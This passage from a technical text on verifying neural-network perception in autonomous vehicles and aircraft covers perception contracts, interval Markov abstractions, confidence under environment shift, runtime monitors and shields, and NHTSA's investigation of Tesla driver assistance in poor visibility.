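Hsieh and colleagues fix the safety requirement and accept whatever conformance results. In their landing study, Li and colleagues instead fix the conformance they want and exclude environment conditions until the system is safe. The remaining conditions are a candidate ODD.

The AutoLand system guides an aircraft from 2.3 km out and 120 m up along a 3° slope to the runway. A neural network finds certain points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to compute the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must abort the landing if it leaves a corridor that narrows towards the touchdown point. The system runs the actual perception code, but the aircraft and the images are simulated.

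The search varies two properties of the light. Ambient brightness runs from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the sun's angle to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians, or about −6° to 34°. It needs one nominal condition in which the system is known to land safely, here a brightness of 1.0 and an angle of 0, and it always keeps this one. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random states and light conditions, run the perception code on the rendered images, and fit a set around the average estimate in each state that is wide enough to hold at least 91% of the estimates.
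2. Compute every path the aircraft could take if each estimate may be anything in its set.
3. If all paths stay in the corridor, stop and return the remaining light conditions as safe. If at some moment all of them are outside it, stop and return a counterexample.
4. If only some paths leave the corridor, split the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the light conditions with the largest errors, and return to step 1.

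After twelve rounds, 92.4% of about 40,000 estimates satisfied Li and colleagues' contract, and the remaining domain had an irregular shape. It excluded most conditions with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also excluded a patch close to the nominal brightness, between 0.95 and 1.1, where the sun stood at 14° to 23° and its glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, the domain kept a patch with brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. Testing brightness and sun angle separately would probably have missed both patches.

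This kind of domain also avoids two problems of the taxiing analysis. It covers a continuous range of light instead of only bright and dark. The light can also change during the approach, because the proof allows any estimate in the set at every step, regardless of the condition that produced it.

The simulated landings match the search results. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings in conditions chosen at random from inside the domain, and all stayed in the corridor. Of 10 landings in conditions that the search had removed, 8 failed. When they widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m and slightly widened the range of starting distances, the search returned a counterexample instead of a domain, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

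Li and colleagues also applied the search to a racing drone that flies through gates in a photorealistic model of their laboratory, with varying fog and darkness. The safe domain was a small region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 flights inside it succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. Because the drone's perception is so sensitive, they required only 70% conformance.

### What happens when estimates fall outside the contract

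The proof requires every estimate to stay inside the contract, so 92.4% is not enough. The share rose to 98.6% during the 30 landings because the aircraft spent most of its time in ordinary states, whereas the fitting data also included unusual ones. That still left 410 of the 30,000 estimates outside the contract, or about 14 per landing, so the theorem didn't apply to the average landing, even though every landing was safe. In one landing, the aircraft left the region that the analysis had computed but stayed within the corridor.

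The main evidence about the actual perception code is that it completed 30 landings without a failure. By the Clopper–Pearson interval, that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The contract makes a much lower rate plausible, since an aircraft that is pushed off course once will usually recover if the next estimates are good. But the proof doesn't cover this recovery, which may fail if bad estimates come in a row. Neither a conformance figure nor a confusion matrix can rule out such a run.

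Engineers could try to raise the share until violations are rare. With 1,000 estimates per landing, a 99% chance of a landing without any violation requires a conformance of about 99.999%. To show this at 99.9% confidence, the level Li and colleagues use, engineers would need about 690,000 independent images without a violation. The formula also assumes that engineers fix the contract before drawing the images, but the algorithm fits the sets to those same images. This probably has little effect with 40,000 images and a simple contract, but it could matter a great deal at a conformance of 99.999%.

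### A domain measured in the simulator's units

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution of samples stays the same in deployment. Their domain is also a region in the space of two Gazebo simulator settings. A brightness of 0.6 has no obvious equivalent on an airfield, so a pilot cannot tell whether the evening light is inside the domain until someone matches the setting to a quantity that instruments can measure.

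A landing ODD also includes conditions other than light. Li and colleagues say they ran a similar analysis for fog and rain but do not report the results. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 lists temperature, wind, visibility, precipitation, sensor noise, and the slope and roughness of the runway for vision-based systems. Each new parameter adds a dimension to the space the search has to sample.

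The range of starting positions is also narrow. In the successful search, the aircraft begins within 5 m of the centreline and within 2 m of the correct height. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a set of landing images for training and testing such systems, defines its domain as a cone of 3° to either side and a glide path between 1.8° and 5.2°. At 2.3 km, this is more than 100 m on either side and heights from roughly 70 to 210 m. AutoLand failed even with a narrower range of heights, from 100 to 140 m.

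### Taking the contract to a real runway

The contract can still be useful on a real runway, because its correctness does not depend on how realistic the simulated images are. Engineers could mount the camera on an aircraft with precise satellite positioning, record the true state and the network's estimate throughout many approaches, and check each estimate against $M(s)$. If every estimate lies inside $M(s)$, the landing is safe for any aircraft that matches the model $f$. Engineers need the Gazebo images only to find a good $M$, whereas in a confusion-matrix abstraction the simulated error rates enter the final probability directly.

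Such a test is also fairly safe, since a human pilot can fly while the network produces estimates without controlling the aircraft. Mitra and colleagues consider labels of this kind reasonably accessible in controlled experiments with instrumented vehicles, though more expensive than simulated ones. If the estimates from real images violate the contract, engineers can fit a new contract to those images and repeat the proof. The computation is quick. Hsieh and colleagues needed between 5 and 23 minutes per contract for the lane-keeping car.

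This is a good argument for contracts, and I would call it the main result of this work, ahead of the simulated domain itself. But the test it defines still has to cover a lot. The estimates must stay inside $M(s)$ in every state the aircraft might reach, including low and crooked approaches that pilots avoid, and in all lighting conditions in the ODD. Ordinary flights would supply thousands of images from the middle of the glide path and hardly any from its edges. The test also doesn't check $f$, so an unexpected gust or a slow actuator could still invalidate the proof.

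*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the aircraft to converge to within 3.6 m of the reference path, rather than only stay in a corridor. It also moves closer to real images by using Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare alongside Gazebo, with brightness between 0.6 and 1 and snow between 0 and 0.4 in the Google Earth views. The algorithm finds a contract and a domain for both sources. The runways and their surroundings are real places, but software sets the snow and the light, and the images don't come from a camera on a landing aircraft. The Google Earth experiments therefore test whether the method can cope with realistic scenery, but not how the network would respond to a wet lens or a low winter sun.

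Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, studied a vision pipeline deployed on a quadcopter. Their contract works in the opposite direction, mapping each estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller can use this set in flight, where only the estimate is available. Engineers need the true position only while learning the sets, and it is far easier to measure in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras than at an airport.

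## A vision-controlled car model checked in a changed environment

Engineers can check a perception contract on a real runway one image at a time, because each estimate lies either inside the allowed set or outside it. The probabilities in a confusion matrix are harder to check. If the matrix gives the estimate "centred" a probability of 90% and the network's first estimate on a real taxiway is "left", the 90% could still be right. Checking it requires many labelled images from the new environment and a rule for deciding how well they agree with the original matrix.

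*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on the control and verification of machines such as cars and drones. These papers often underspecify their assumptions about perception. One of these assumptions is that deployment brings no distribution shift, and engineers can test it. Peper and colleagues propose a test that gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that an old abstraction still describes the system in a new environment.

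### The mountain car

The main example is the mountain car, a standard machine learning exercise that exists only in software. A car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to push it straight up, so the car must first roll up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. The car's position $x$ ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity $v$ from −0.07 to 0.07. At each time step the controller pushes left, pushes right or does nothing.

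The controller receives the true velocity, but a neural network estimates the position from a picture of the whole scene. The network comes from Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. Peper and colleagues make the position harder to estimate by adding random noise to the pixels. In one of their sample pictures, the estimate is off by 0.01 without noise and by 0.25, a seventh of the track, at the noise level they chose for the original environment.

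### From images to a worst case

To build the abstraction, Peper and colleagues first divide the car's positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles. They place the car in each tile and run the network on 100 noisy images from each, 100,800 in all. They then sort the network's errors into bins 0.1 wide and count how many errors from each tile fall into each bin. They turn these counts into probabilities with confidence intervals, which gives an interval Markov model (in full, an interval Markov decision process).

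In an invented example, a car on one tile of the right-hand hill keeps climbing if the estimate is good and rolls back if it is bad, and 90 of the 100 estimates are good. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a good estimate is 82.4% to 95.1%, so the transition "keeps climbing" has this range instead of the single value 90%.

The second step is to compute the worst case that the ranges allow. In the example, the worst case is 82.4%. The difference from 90% looks small, but it grows with the number of transitions. If the car has to get through ten such tiles in a row, the raw counts give a success probability of 35% and the worst case gives 14%. For the whole model, the worst-case probability $w_k(s)$ of reaching the goal within $k$ steps from tile $s$ is

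$$w_k(s) = \min_{p}\ \sum_{\hat{s}} p(\hat{s}) \min_{s' \in N(s,\hat{s})} w_{k-1}(s')$$

where $w$ is 1 at the goal and $w_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The first minimum is over all probabilities $p$ that lie inside the ranges for $s$ and add up to 1. The second is there because a tile has some width. Two cars in the same tile with the same estimate may land in different tiles, and $N(s,\hat{s})$ is the set of tiles they may land in. The PRISM model checker assumes the least favourable one every time.

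Peper and colleagues find $N$ by calculating where the corners of each tile end up and including everything in between. This method could miss transitions, because a neural controller may behave differently in the middle of a tile than at its corners, but in their tests the model included every transition that occurred in the real runs. The model also allowed about five times as many transitions as the real system, and each extra transition can lower the worst case.

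Peper and colleagues widen the ranges so that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, all the ranges for a single tile are correct at once. However, their theorem needs the ranges to be correct in all 1,008 tiles at once. At 95% per tile, up to 50 tiles could have a range that misses the true value, although the number is probably smaller because Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative. The published algorithm also computes ranges only for errors that occurred at least once, so rare errors may be missing, as they were in the taxiing analysis.

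### Comparing the ranges with new data

In the third step, which is the new one, engineers collect labelled runs in the changed environment and use them to form a belief about the probabilities there. They then calculate how much of that belief lies inside the old ranges. Peper and colleagues wanted a graded answer, whereas a conventional hypothesis test would only reject the old model or fail to reject it.

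The belief starts from a uniform prior, in which every probability of a good estimate is equally plausible before any data arrive. Suppose the new environment yields 50 labelled images from the invented tile and 45 estimates are good. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of a probability $p$ is then proportional to $p^{45}(1-p)^5$. The confidence for this tile is the share of the belief between the ends of the old range:

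$$1-\gamma_s = \frac{\int_{0.824}^{0.951} p^{45}(1-p)^{5}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1} p^{45}(1-p)^{5}\,dp} \approx 0.87$$

With more than two error bins, the belief becomes a Dirichlet distribution, which applies the same idea to several probabilities that add up to 1. The integral then has no simple solution, so Peper and colleagues draw random samples from the belief and count how many fall inside all the ranges.

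The next table repeats the calculation for other results in the new environment. The last column uses the wider range that the original 100 images give at 99.9% confidence.

| Good estimates in the new environment | Confidence, range 82.4–95.1% | Confidence, range 76.6–97.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 87% | 99% |
| 35 of 50 | 1% | 12% |
| 50 of 50 | 8% | 24% |
| No images yet | 13% | 21% |

In the first two rows, as one would hope, the confidence is high when the network does about as well as before and close to zero when it does much worse.

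In the third row the network makes no errors, yet the confidence is only 8%, because the true probability is probably above the top of the old range. The car is safer than before, and the old worst case of 82.4% almost certainly still holds. A low confidence therefore means that the new environment is different, and finding out whether it is more dangerous takes further analysis.

The last row comes entirely from the prior. With two outcomes and 50 images the prior hardly matters, but its weight grows with the number of error bins, because each bin starts with one imaginary image. In an example from Peper and colleagues, 28 real estimates are sorted into 11 bins, and seven of the bins are empty. In the resulting belief, those seven bins have a combined probability of 18%, although none of the 28 estimates had such an error. Simulated images could supply a better-informed prior than the uniform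 one.

### The nested guarantee

The guarantee for the new environment $E'$ has the same nested form as the one for the original environment, but the outer probability now refers to the belief instead of to unlucky sampling. With $B'$ for the belief after seeing the new data, $M$ for a system drawn from it, $\tau$ for a run and $\varphi$ for the safety property, it reads

$$\Pr_{M \sim B'}\Big[\Pr_{\tau \sim M}(\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\gamma$$

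This means that, given the prior and the new data, one should believe with probability at least $1-\gamma$ that the system succeeds in at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of its runs in the new environment. Peper and colleagues write the outer probability as a probability over datasets, but they calculate $\gamma$ from the belief, so it depends on the prior.

The proof uses the fact that every system whose probabilities lie inside the ranges succeeds with probability at least $1-\beta$, the worst case. One believes with probability $1-\gamma$ that the new system's probabilities lie inside the ranges, and if they do, the bound applies to it. The theorem gives no guarantee if they lie outside.

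Keeping the two figures separate is more useful than multiplying them into a single probability of success, because they have different remedies. More labelled images from the new environment can raise or lower $1-\gamma$ but do not change $1-\beta$.

The confidence level of the original ranges does not appear in this guarantee. Once engineers compare the ranges with data from $E'$, it no longer matters where the ranges came from. They could be confidence intervals from old images or numbers an expert made up.

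### What the experiments found

Peper and colleagues tested a changed environment only on a second, simpler system. A point moves across a 12-by-12 square towards a waypoint and must get within 2 units of it in under 100 steps without touching two of the walls. Random noise in the waypoint's estimated position replaces the camera and network.

Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and drew 200 estimates in each. PRISM's worst-case probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a start close to the waypoint. In 1,000 actual runs the point succeeded every time, so these bounds are correct but very cautious. They also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, tiles 1 unit wide gave a bound of 3.6%, tiles 0.75 wide gave 69.5% and tiles 0.5 wide gave 99.98%. The 69% bound from the far corner also comes from tiles 0.5 wide, and Peper and colleagues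 do not explain why it differs from the 99.98%. A low bound may therefore be due mainly to coarse tiles rather than to the system.

To change the environment, they added a constant offset to the noise, so that the estimated waypoint was wrong in a consistent direction. They collected 1,000 runs in each of ten shifted environments, and four more sets without a shift. The confidence was 65%, 71%, 76% and 78% for the unshifted sets and 0 for all ten shifted sets.

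The separation is perfect, but the shifts were large. The smallest was 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target, and it cut the success rate from 100% to 50.5%. At 3 units, only 2.5% of runs succeeded. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they were not certain whether those environments counted as different. A measure like this would be useful for small shifts, because the problem is obvious without it when half the runs fail.

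The percentages are also medians. Peper and colleagues calculate a confidence for each tile and report the median because tiles with few images would otherwise lower the figure. The theorem requires the new system to lie inside the ranges in every tile at once. The beliefs for different tiles are independent, so the joint confidence is the product of the confidences for each tile. Even in the best unshifted set, at least half the tiles have a confidence of 78% or less. If the runs passed through just 100 tiles, the product would be at most $0.78^{50}$, or about 4 in a million. Taken literally, the nested guarantee therefore gives almost no assurance, even for an environment that has not changed. The median may still work well as a warning sign, which is how the experiment uses it.

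Guaranteeing the whole system with 95% confidence would require about 99.95% confidence in each of 100 tiles. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing the check on the tiles that contribute most to the safety calculation, which would leave considerably fewer confidence values to multiply together.

For the mountain car, the goal was to reach a position of 0.45 within 200 steps. The worst-case probability was 99.91% from two starting states: position 0.2 at a velocity of 0.07, and position 0.3 at 0.06. Both are high on the right-hand hill, with the car already racing towards the goal. In the standard version of the exercise the velocity changes by

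$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,u_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t)$$

where $u_t$ is −1 for a push to the left, 0 for none and 1 for a push to the right, and the new velocity is then added to the position. Working through these equations by hand, the car passes 0.45 on the fourth step from the first state and on the third step from the second, even if the controller pushes left every time. The network could therefore report anything at all and the car would still succeed. Peper and colleagues give no figure for a car at rest in the valley, which is where Waite and colleagues start it and where the controller needs the network. They do say that systems like this one are hard to verify, because coarse tiles make the bounds too cautious and fine ones make the model too large.

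The validation used 50 more runs at the same noise level, so it did not test the mountain car model in a changed environment. Such a test would have been easy to add, since the paper's sample pictures include two higher noise levels, at which the network is off by 0.46 and 0.58. If each of the 50 runs lasted the full 200 steps, they contained 10,000 images, or about ten per tile. With 11 error bins, the imaginary images in the prior would then carry about as much weight as the real ones.

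### Wider ranges fit more environments and prove less

In both systems, Peper and colleagues varied the confidence level of the original ranges and found a tradeoff between the guarantee's confidence and its worst case. The invented tile shows the same tradeoff. When 45 of 50 new estimates are good, going from the narrow range to the wide one raises the confidence from 87% to 99% but lowers the worst case from 82.4% to 76.6%. A range from 0 to 100% would fit every possible environment, but it couldn't be used to prove anything.

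More data from the old environment can therefore make the guarantee harder to carry over. Suppose the engineers had collected 1,000 original images and found 900 good estimates. The 95% range would shrink to between 88.0% and 91.8%. With the same 45 good estimates out of 50 in the new environment, the confidence that the new rate falls within the range would drop from 87% to about 35%. Neither environment would have changed, but the engineers would know the old rate more precisely, so the new rate would have to fall within a narrower range.

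The width of each range allows for sampling error in the old environment and is also the only allowance for differences in the new one, but there's no reason both should need the same width. Since the guarantee for $E'$ holds however engineers choose the ranges, they could instead decide which success probability they need, find the widest ranges for which they can still prove it, and then check whether the new data lie inside. Hsieh and colleagues set the size of their contracts for the lane-keeping car this way. A range with no upper limit on good estimates would also solve the problem of the network that improves, at least in a simple case like the invented tile, where it is clear which errors are harmful.

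### What the labels could do instead

The third step needs labelled runs from the new environment, which some systems don't have before deployment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of nuclear sites, where simulation is the closest engineers can get to reality beforehand.

Where labelled runs exist, engineers can use them more simply. From the 1,000 successful runs of the moving point, they can conclude directly, at 99% confidence, that it succeeds at least 99.5% of the time, whereas the abstraction's lower limit in the same experiment was 58%. They could also build a new abstraction from the new data alone. In the invented tile, 45 good estimates out of 50 give a 95% interval with a lower end of 78.2%. The old range gives 82.4% at 87% confidence, which isn't obviously better, although it draws on 100 more images. Those images add so little because they only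 set the range, and the initial belief about the new environment doesn't use them.

The abstraction is useful when counting successful runs is impossible or wasteful. As in the landing test with a human pilot, engineers can measure a network's errors in a new city without letting it steer. If they later change the controller, they can't use the old success counts, but they can keep the error probabilities for each state and repeat only the model checking. The moving point took about two minutes to model and the mountain car about five.

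The check would miss two kinds of change. It counts errors in each state, so the old ranges would fit bunched errors, as in the low-sun example, just as well as scattered ones. The experiment could not have revealed this problem because the noise in the mountain car's images is generated anew at every step. The check also ignores the dynamics, so it could give a confidence near 100% for a car on ice.

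Later work from the same group deals with errors in runs, but not with a change of environment. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) bound the network's error over a whole run, so their guarantee doesn't require one error to be independent of the next. It still assumes that the runs in the dataset come from the system as deployed. They tested the method on the mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), another study of vision-based control, also used the mountain car, along with two similar exercises and a braking system in the CARLA simulator. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses probability ranges of the same kind to block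 unsafe actions while a system is running.

Nobody appears to have published work that applies the three steps to photographs from a real camera. The TEA Lab at the University of Florida, which developed the method with researchers in Illinois, describes it as one step in a long journey towards practical methods for real-world autonomy. Peper and colleagues plan to try it on racing drones and on landing small fixed-wing aircraft. They also mention new techniques that turn photographs of a place into a photorealistic simulation of it, but they write that it is an open question whether an abstraction built from such a simulation would be sound for the real place.

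## Detecting during operation that the system has left its domain

Comparing old error rates with labelled runs from a new environment takes days or weeks. An aircraft that taxis into a rain shower has only seconds and no labels, so it needs some other way to detect that it has left the domain its guarantee covers.

A perception contract lists the allowed estimates for each state, but it can't be used directly as an alarm. Mitra and colleagues point out that checking an estimate against the list requires the true state, which nobody knows during operation. The environment is also only partly observable. A car can get the time of day from a clock, but it may have no reliable measurement of where the other vehicles are.

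A system can also fail inside its stated ODD. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes more than 4,000 simulated runs of TaxiNet in its nominal conditions, which included daylight hours and some rain. TaxiNet brought the aircraft to the centreline as required in only 55.2% of the runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. A useful monitor therefore has to identify the smaller set of conditions in which the system works.

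### Learning a monitor from measurable variables

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn such a monitor for TaxiNet. They first write the operating conditions as a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The program draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm, adds rain in a third of cases, picks a cloud type that fits, and places the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

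1. Simulate 500 runs in X-Plane and record them.
2. Keep only the variables that the aircraft could measure reliably in operation. Weather and time of day stay, while the camera images and TaxiNet's own estimates go, since they are what the monitor is supposed to check.
3. Cut the recordings into short windows and label each by what happens next. A window is good if the aircraft meets its requirement in at least 8 of 10 time steps, counted from 5 steps after the window. The requirement is to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
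4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the window.

Step 3 includes the delay so that the alarm comes early enough to act on. When the tree predicts trouble, the system switches to a safe controller, which in these experiments is a simple program that imitates a human pilot.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors and most simulated runs ended off the runway. Alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when the aircraft cast no shadow.

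With this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The weather and time of day do not indicate where the skid marks are, so more simulations would not have helped. Torfah and colleagues added a skid-mark variable and lengthened the window to 10 steps. The second monitor raised an alarm after 10 steps on the marks, the safe controller steered the aircraft back, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended.

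Torfah and colleagues describe the monitor's false and missed alarms only in words. They weighted the tree towards caution, which produced more false alarms and fewer misses when the aircraft left the runway. They decided against a monitor that never misses because it would sound so often that people would ignore it. That choice is sensible, but without rates for either kind of error, nobody can include the monitor in a calculation of the aircraft's safety.

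X-Plane supplies the positions of the skid marks, but a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map of them or a second vision system, which would have its own domain. The monitor has its own domain too. With enough simulated data, learning theory can guarantee that the monitor will probably be right on most runs drawn from the same Scenic program, but that program contains no snow. The 500 runs also cover only a small part of the program's own range. In one rough division of the data, Torfah and colleagues count 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels and 8 starting positions. That makes 3,072 combinations, so the runs started in at most a sixth of them.

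### A shield that works from known error rates

If nobody can measure the environment, the system can still make better use of the network's estimates. A *shield* is a program that checks each command before the vehicle carries it out and blocks any that could be unsafe. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal build a shield that tracks where the vehicle probably is.

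The shield keeps a *belief* $b$, which gives the probability of each true state in view of all commands and estimates so far. Let $P_u(s,s')$ be the probability that command $u$ moves the vehicle from $s$ to $s'$, and $\alpha(s',\hat{s})$ the probability of estimate $\hat{s}$ in state $s'$, as in the confusion matrix. After command $u$ and estimate $\hat{s}$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\alpha(s',\hat{s})\sum_{s} P_u(s,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}\alpha(s'',\hat{s})\sum_{s} P_u(s,s'')\,b(s)}$$

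The sum in the numerator predicts where the command has taken the vehicle, and the factor in front of it updates that prediction using the new estimate. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Scarbro and Mangal know each $\alpha$ only as a Clopper–Pearson range, so they must consider a set of possible beliefs. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, so they replace it with a larger, simpler one, the *envelope*, which sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each state. A separate table lists the safe commands for every true state. The shield permits a command only if it is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under every belief in the envelope.

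Their worked example has two states, which we can call "centred" and "near the edge". The vehicle stays where it is, and the probability that it is centred lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reports "centred", which it does 70–90% of the time from the centre and 20–40% of the time from the edge. The worst case combines the lowest starting belief with the least informative error rates:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

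The best case is 0.87. The shield allows a command that is safe only in the centre if $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it if $\beta$ is 0.6.

The guarantee has the same nested form as those of Peper and colleagues. If $\gamma$ is the probability that a safe command keeps the vehicle in the safe set for one step, and $\lambda$ is the confidence that all the true error rates lie inside their ranges, then

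$$\Pr_D\big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\big] \ge \lambda$$

The bound shrinks quickly with the number of steps. For TaxiNet, with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.95$ and 20 steps, it is 36%. In simulation, 66% to 73% of runs with these settings avoided failure.

### Results on the four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulations for each setting and counted how many runs failed and how many got stuck, meaning that the shield had blocked every command. They compared the envelope with a simpler shield that ignores the ranges and uses the measured error rates as they are. These are the results at the setting with the fewest failures, with error rates drawn at random from the ranges:

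| System | Envelope: failed | Envelope: stuck | Simpler shield: failed | Simpler shield: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| Obstacle | 6% | 80% | 16% | 52% |

In Obstacle, a robot on a grid must infer which of 50 states it is in from only 3 possible readings. The envelope avoided more failures in this system, but four runs in five ended with the robot unable to move. The other two systems, CartPole and Refuel, were too large for the envelope. In CartPole, which balances a pole on a cart, the readings almost determine the true state, and every shield that could run completed 97–99% of runs safely at its best setting. In Refuel, a robot on a grid has a limited fuel tank and no direct reading of whether the tank is empty. A version of the envelope that uses random samples to reduce computation had no failures in Refuel because it blocked every run. A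 shield with no memory completed about 97% of runs at a looser setting.

The TaxiNet result is probably slightly optimistic. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of $\beta$ and reported the one with the fewest failures in those same runs, which favours values that did well by chance. The envelope failed in 25.5% of runs at $\beta = 0.90$ and in 34% at the stricter 0.95. A stricter shield shouldn't fail more often, so some of the difference is probably due to chance, but the shield also replaces each command it blocks with a random permitted one, which may contribute.

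### When the error rates leave their ranges

Scarbro and Mangal also searched for the error rates that cause the most failures, but only within the ranges, and their theorem doesn't cover rates outside them. In the two-state example, suppose that in rain the network reports "centred" 80% of the time from the edge, instead of 20–40%, and still 70% of the time from the centre. A "centred" report is now slightly more likely from the edge, so each one should lower the probability the shield assigns to the vehicle being centred.

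The shield still uses the old ranges, so five such reports in a row raise its worst-case probability that the vehicle is centred from 0.4 to 0.92. With the true error rates, the same reports lower the probability from 0.4 to 0.25. A shield with $\beta = 0.9$ would therefore permit a command that is unsafe three times out of four, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the mistake.

Lasting errors have a similar effect even when the average rates are right. If one wrong report makes the next report almost certain to be wrong too, five in a row contain little more information than one, but the belief update counts them as five separate pieces of evidence.

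### Detectors of unfamiliar images

The images contain information that the network's estimates leave out. A rainy image may look unlike anything in the training data even if the network outputs "centred" with high confidence. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a detector for such images alongside two other monitors. The task was to find the runway in simulated landing images.

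The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite and inertial sensors could supply, with the permitted approach cone. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor can't check this because the dataset has no record of the weather. The detector of unfamiliar images measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The last monitor compares the neuron values behind a reported runway with those in correct detections and rejects the image if they differ, much as TaxiNet's run-time guard does.

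The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The first three columns of figures below give shares of all the images. The last column, calculated from those three, gives the network's error rate on the images that a monitor let through.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
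| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half the errors, and Dario and colleagues argue that they complement each other because their gains add up. The last column is less encouraging, since the three monitors reject 41% of all images and the error rate on the rest falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The ODD monitor and the detector of unfamiliar images do hardly better than rejecting the same number of images at random, and the gains from random rejection would also nearly add up. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

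The detector of unfamiliar images does much better when the images are visibly degraded. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the detector missed only 4% of the network's errors, but it rejected about 95% of all images, most of which the network would have handled correctly. With strong noise, it rejected every image. The monitor inside the network missed most of these errors, probably because it examines only the runways that the network reports and has nothing to check when the network finds none.

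A medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%. The detector rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as of the clear ones, and missed 85% of the errors. The blur apparently changed its four measurements little. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warns that very good results at recognising unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and argues for judging monitors by the errors they catch.

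### Why an alarm does not restore the probability

Mitra and colleagues suggest combining probabilistic abstractions with such detectors, as future work. For a single trip, a simple bound shows what the combination would need:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le p + qm + (q+a)\,r$$

Here $p$ is the failure probability proved inside the domain, $q$ the probability of leaving the domain, $m$ the probability that the monitor misses the exit, $a$ the probability of a false alarm, and $r$ the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. The original proof establishes only $p$. Engineers can measure $a$ inside the domain, and they might estimate $q$ from weather records if they know which weather is a problem.

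The term $m$ is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the vehicle meets outside the domain. In the runway tests, the same detector missed 4% of errors in heavy fog and 85% behind frosted glass. Without a list of all possible conditions, the only safe value for $m$ is 1, and then the monitor does not reduce the $q$ term.

The old error rates may not hold even when the detector raises no alarm. The network was wrong on 19.9% of the clear images that the detector accepted and on 40.6% of the blurred images that it accepted. An abstraction built from accepted clear images would therefore give about half the true error rate behind frosted glass, with no more alarms than usual. An alarm can still prevent an accident if a good fallback is ready, but it doesn't show how likely the network is to be right in the new conditions.

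### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

In cars already on the road, the driver is often the fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras while the driver supervises. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 2.4 million cars with this system after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

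In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that comes before it can seek a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective. The upgrade focuses on the software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Such a late alert helps little more than none at all, because even an attentive driver needs time to look up, understand the situation and brake.

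## How many labelled images an abstraction needs and what they cost

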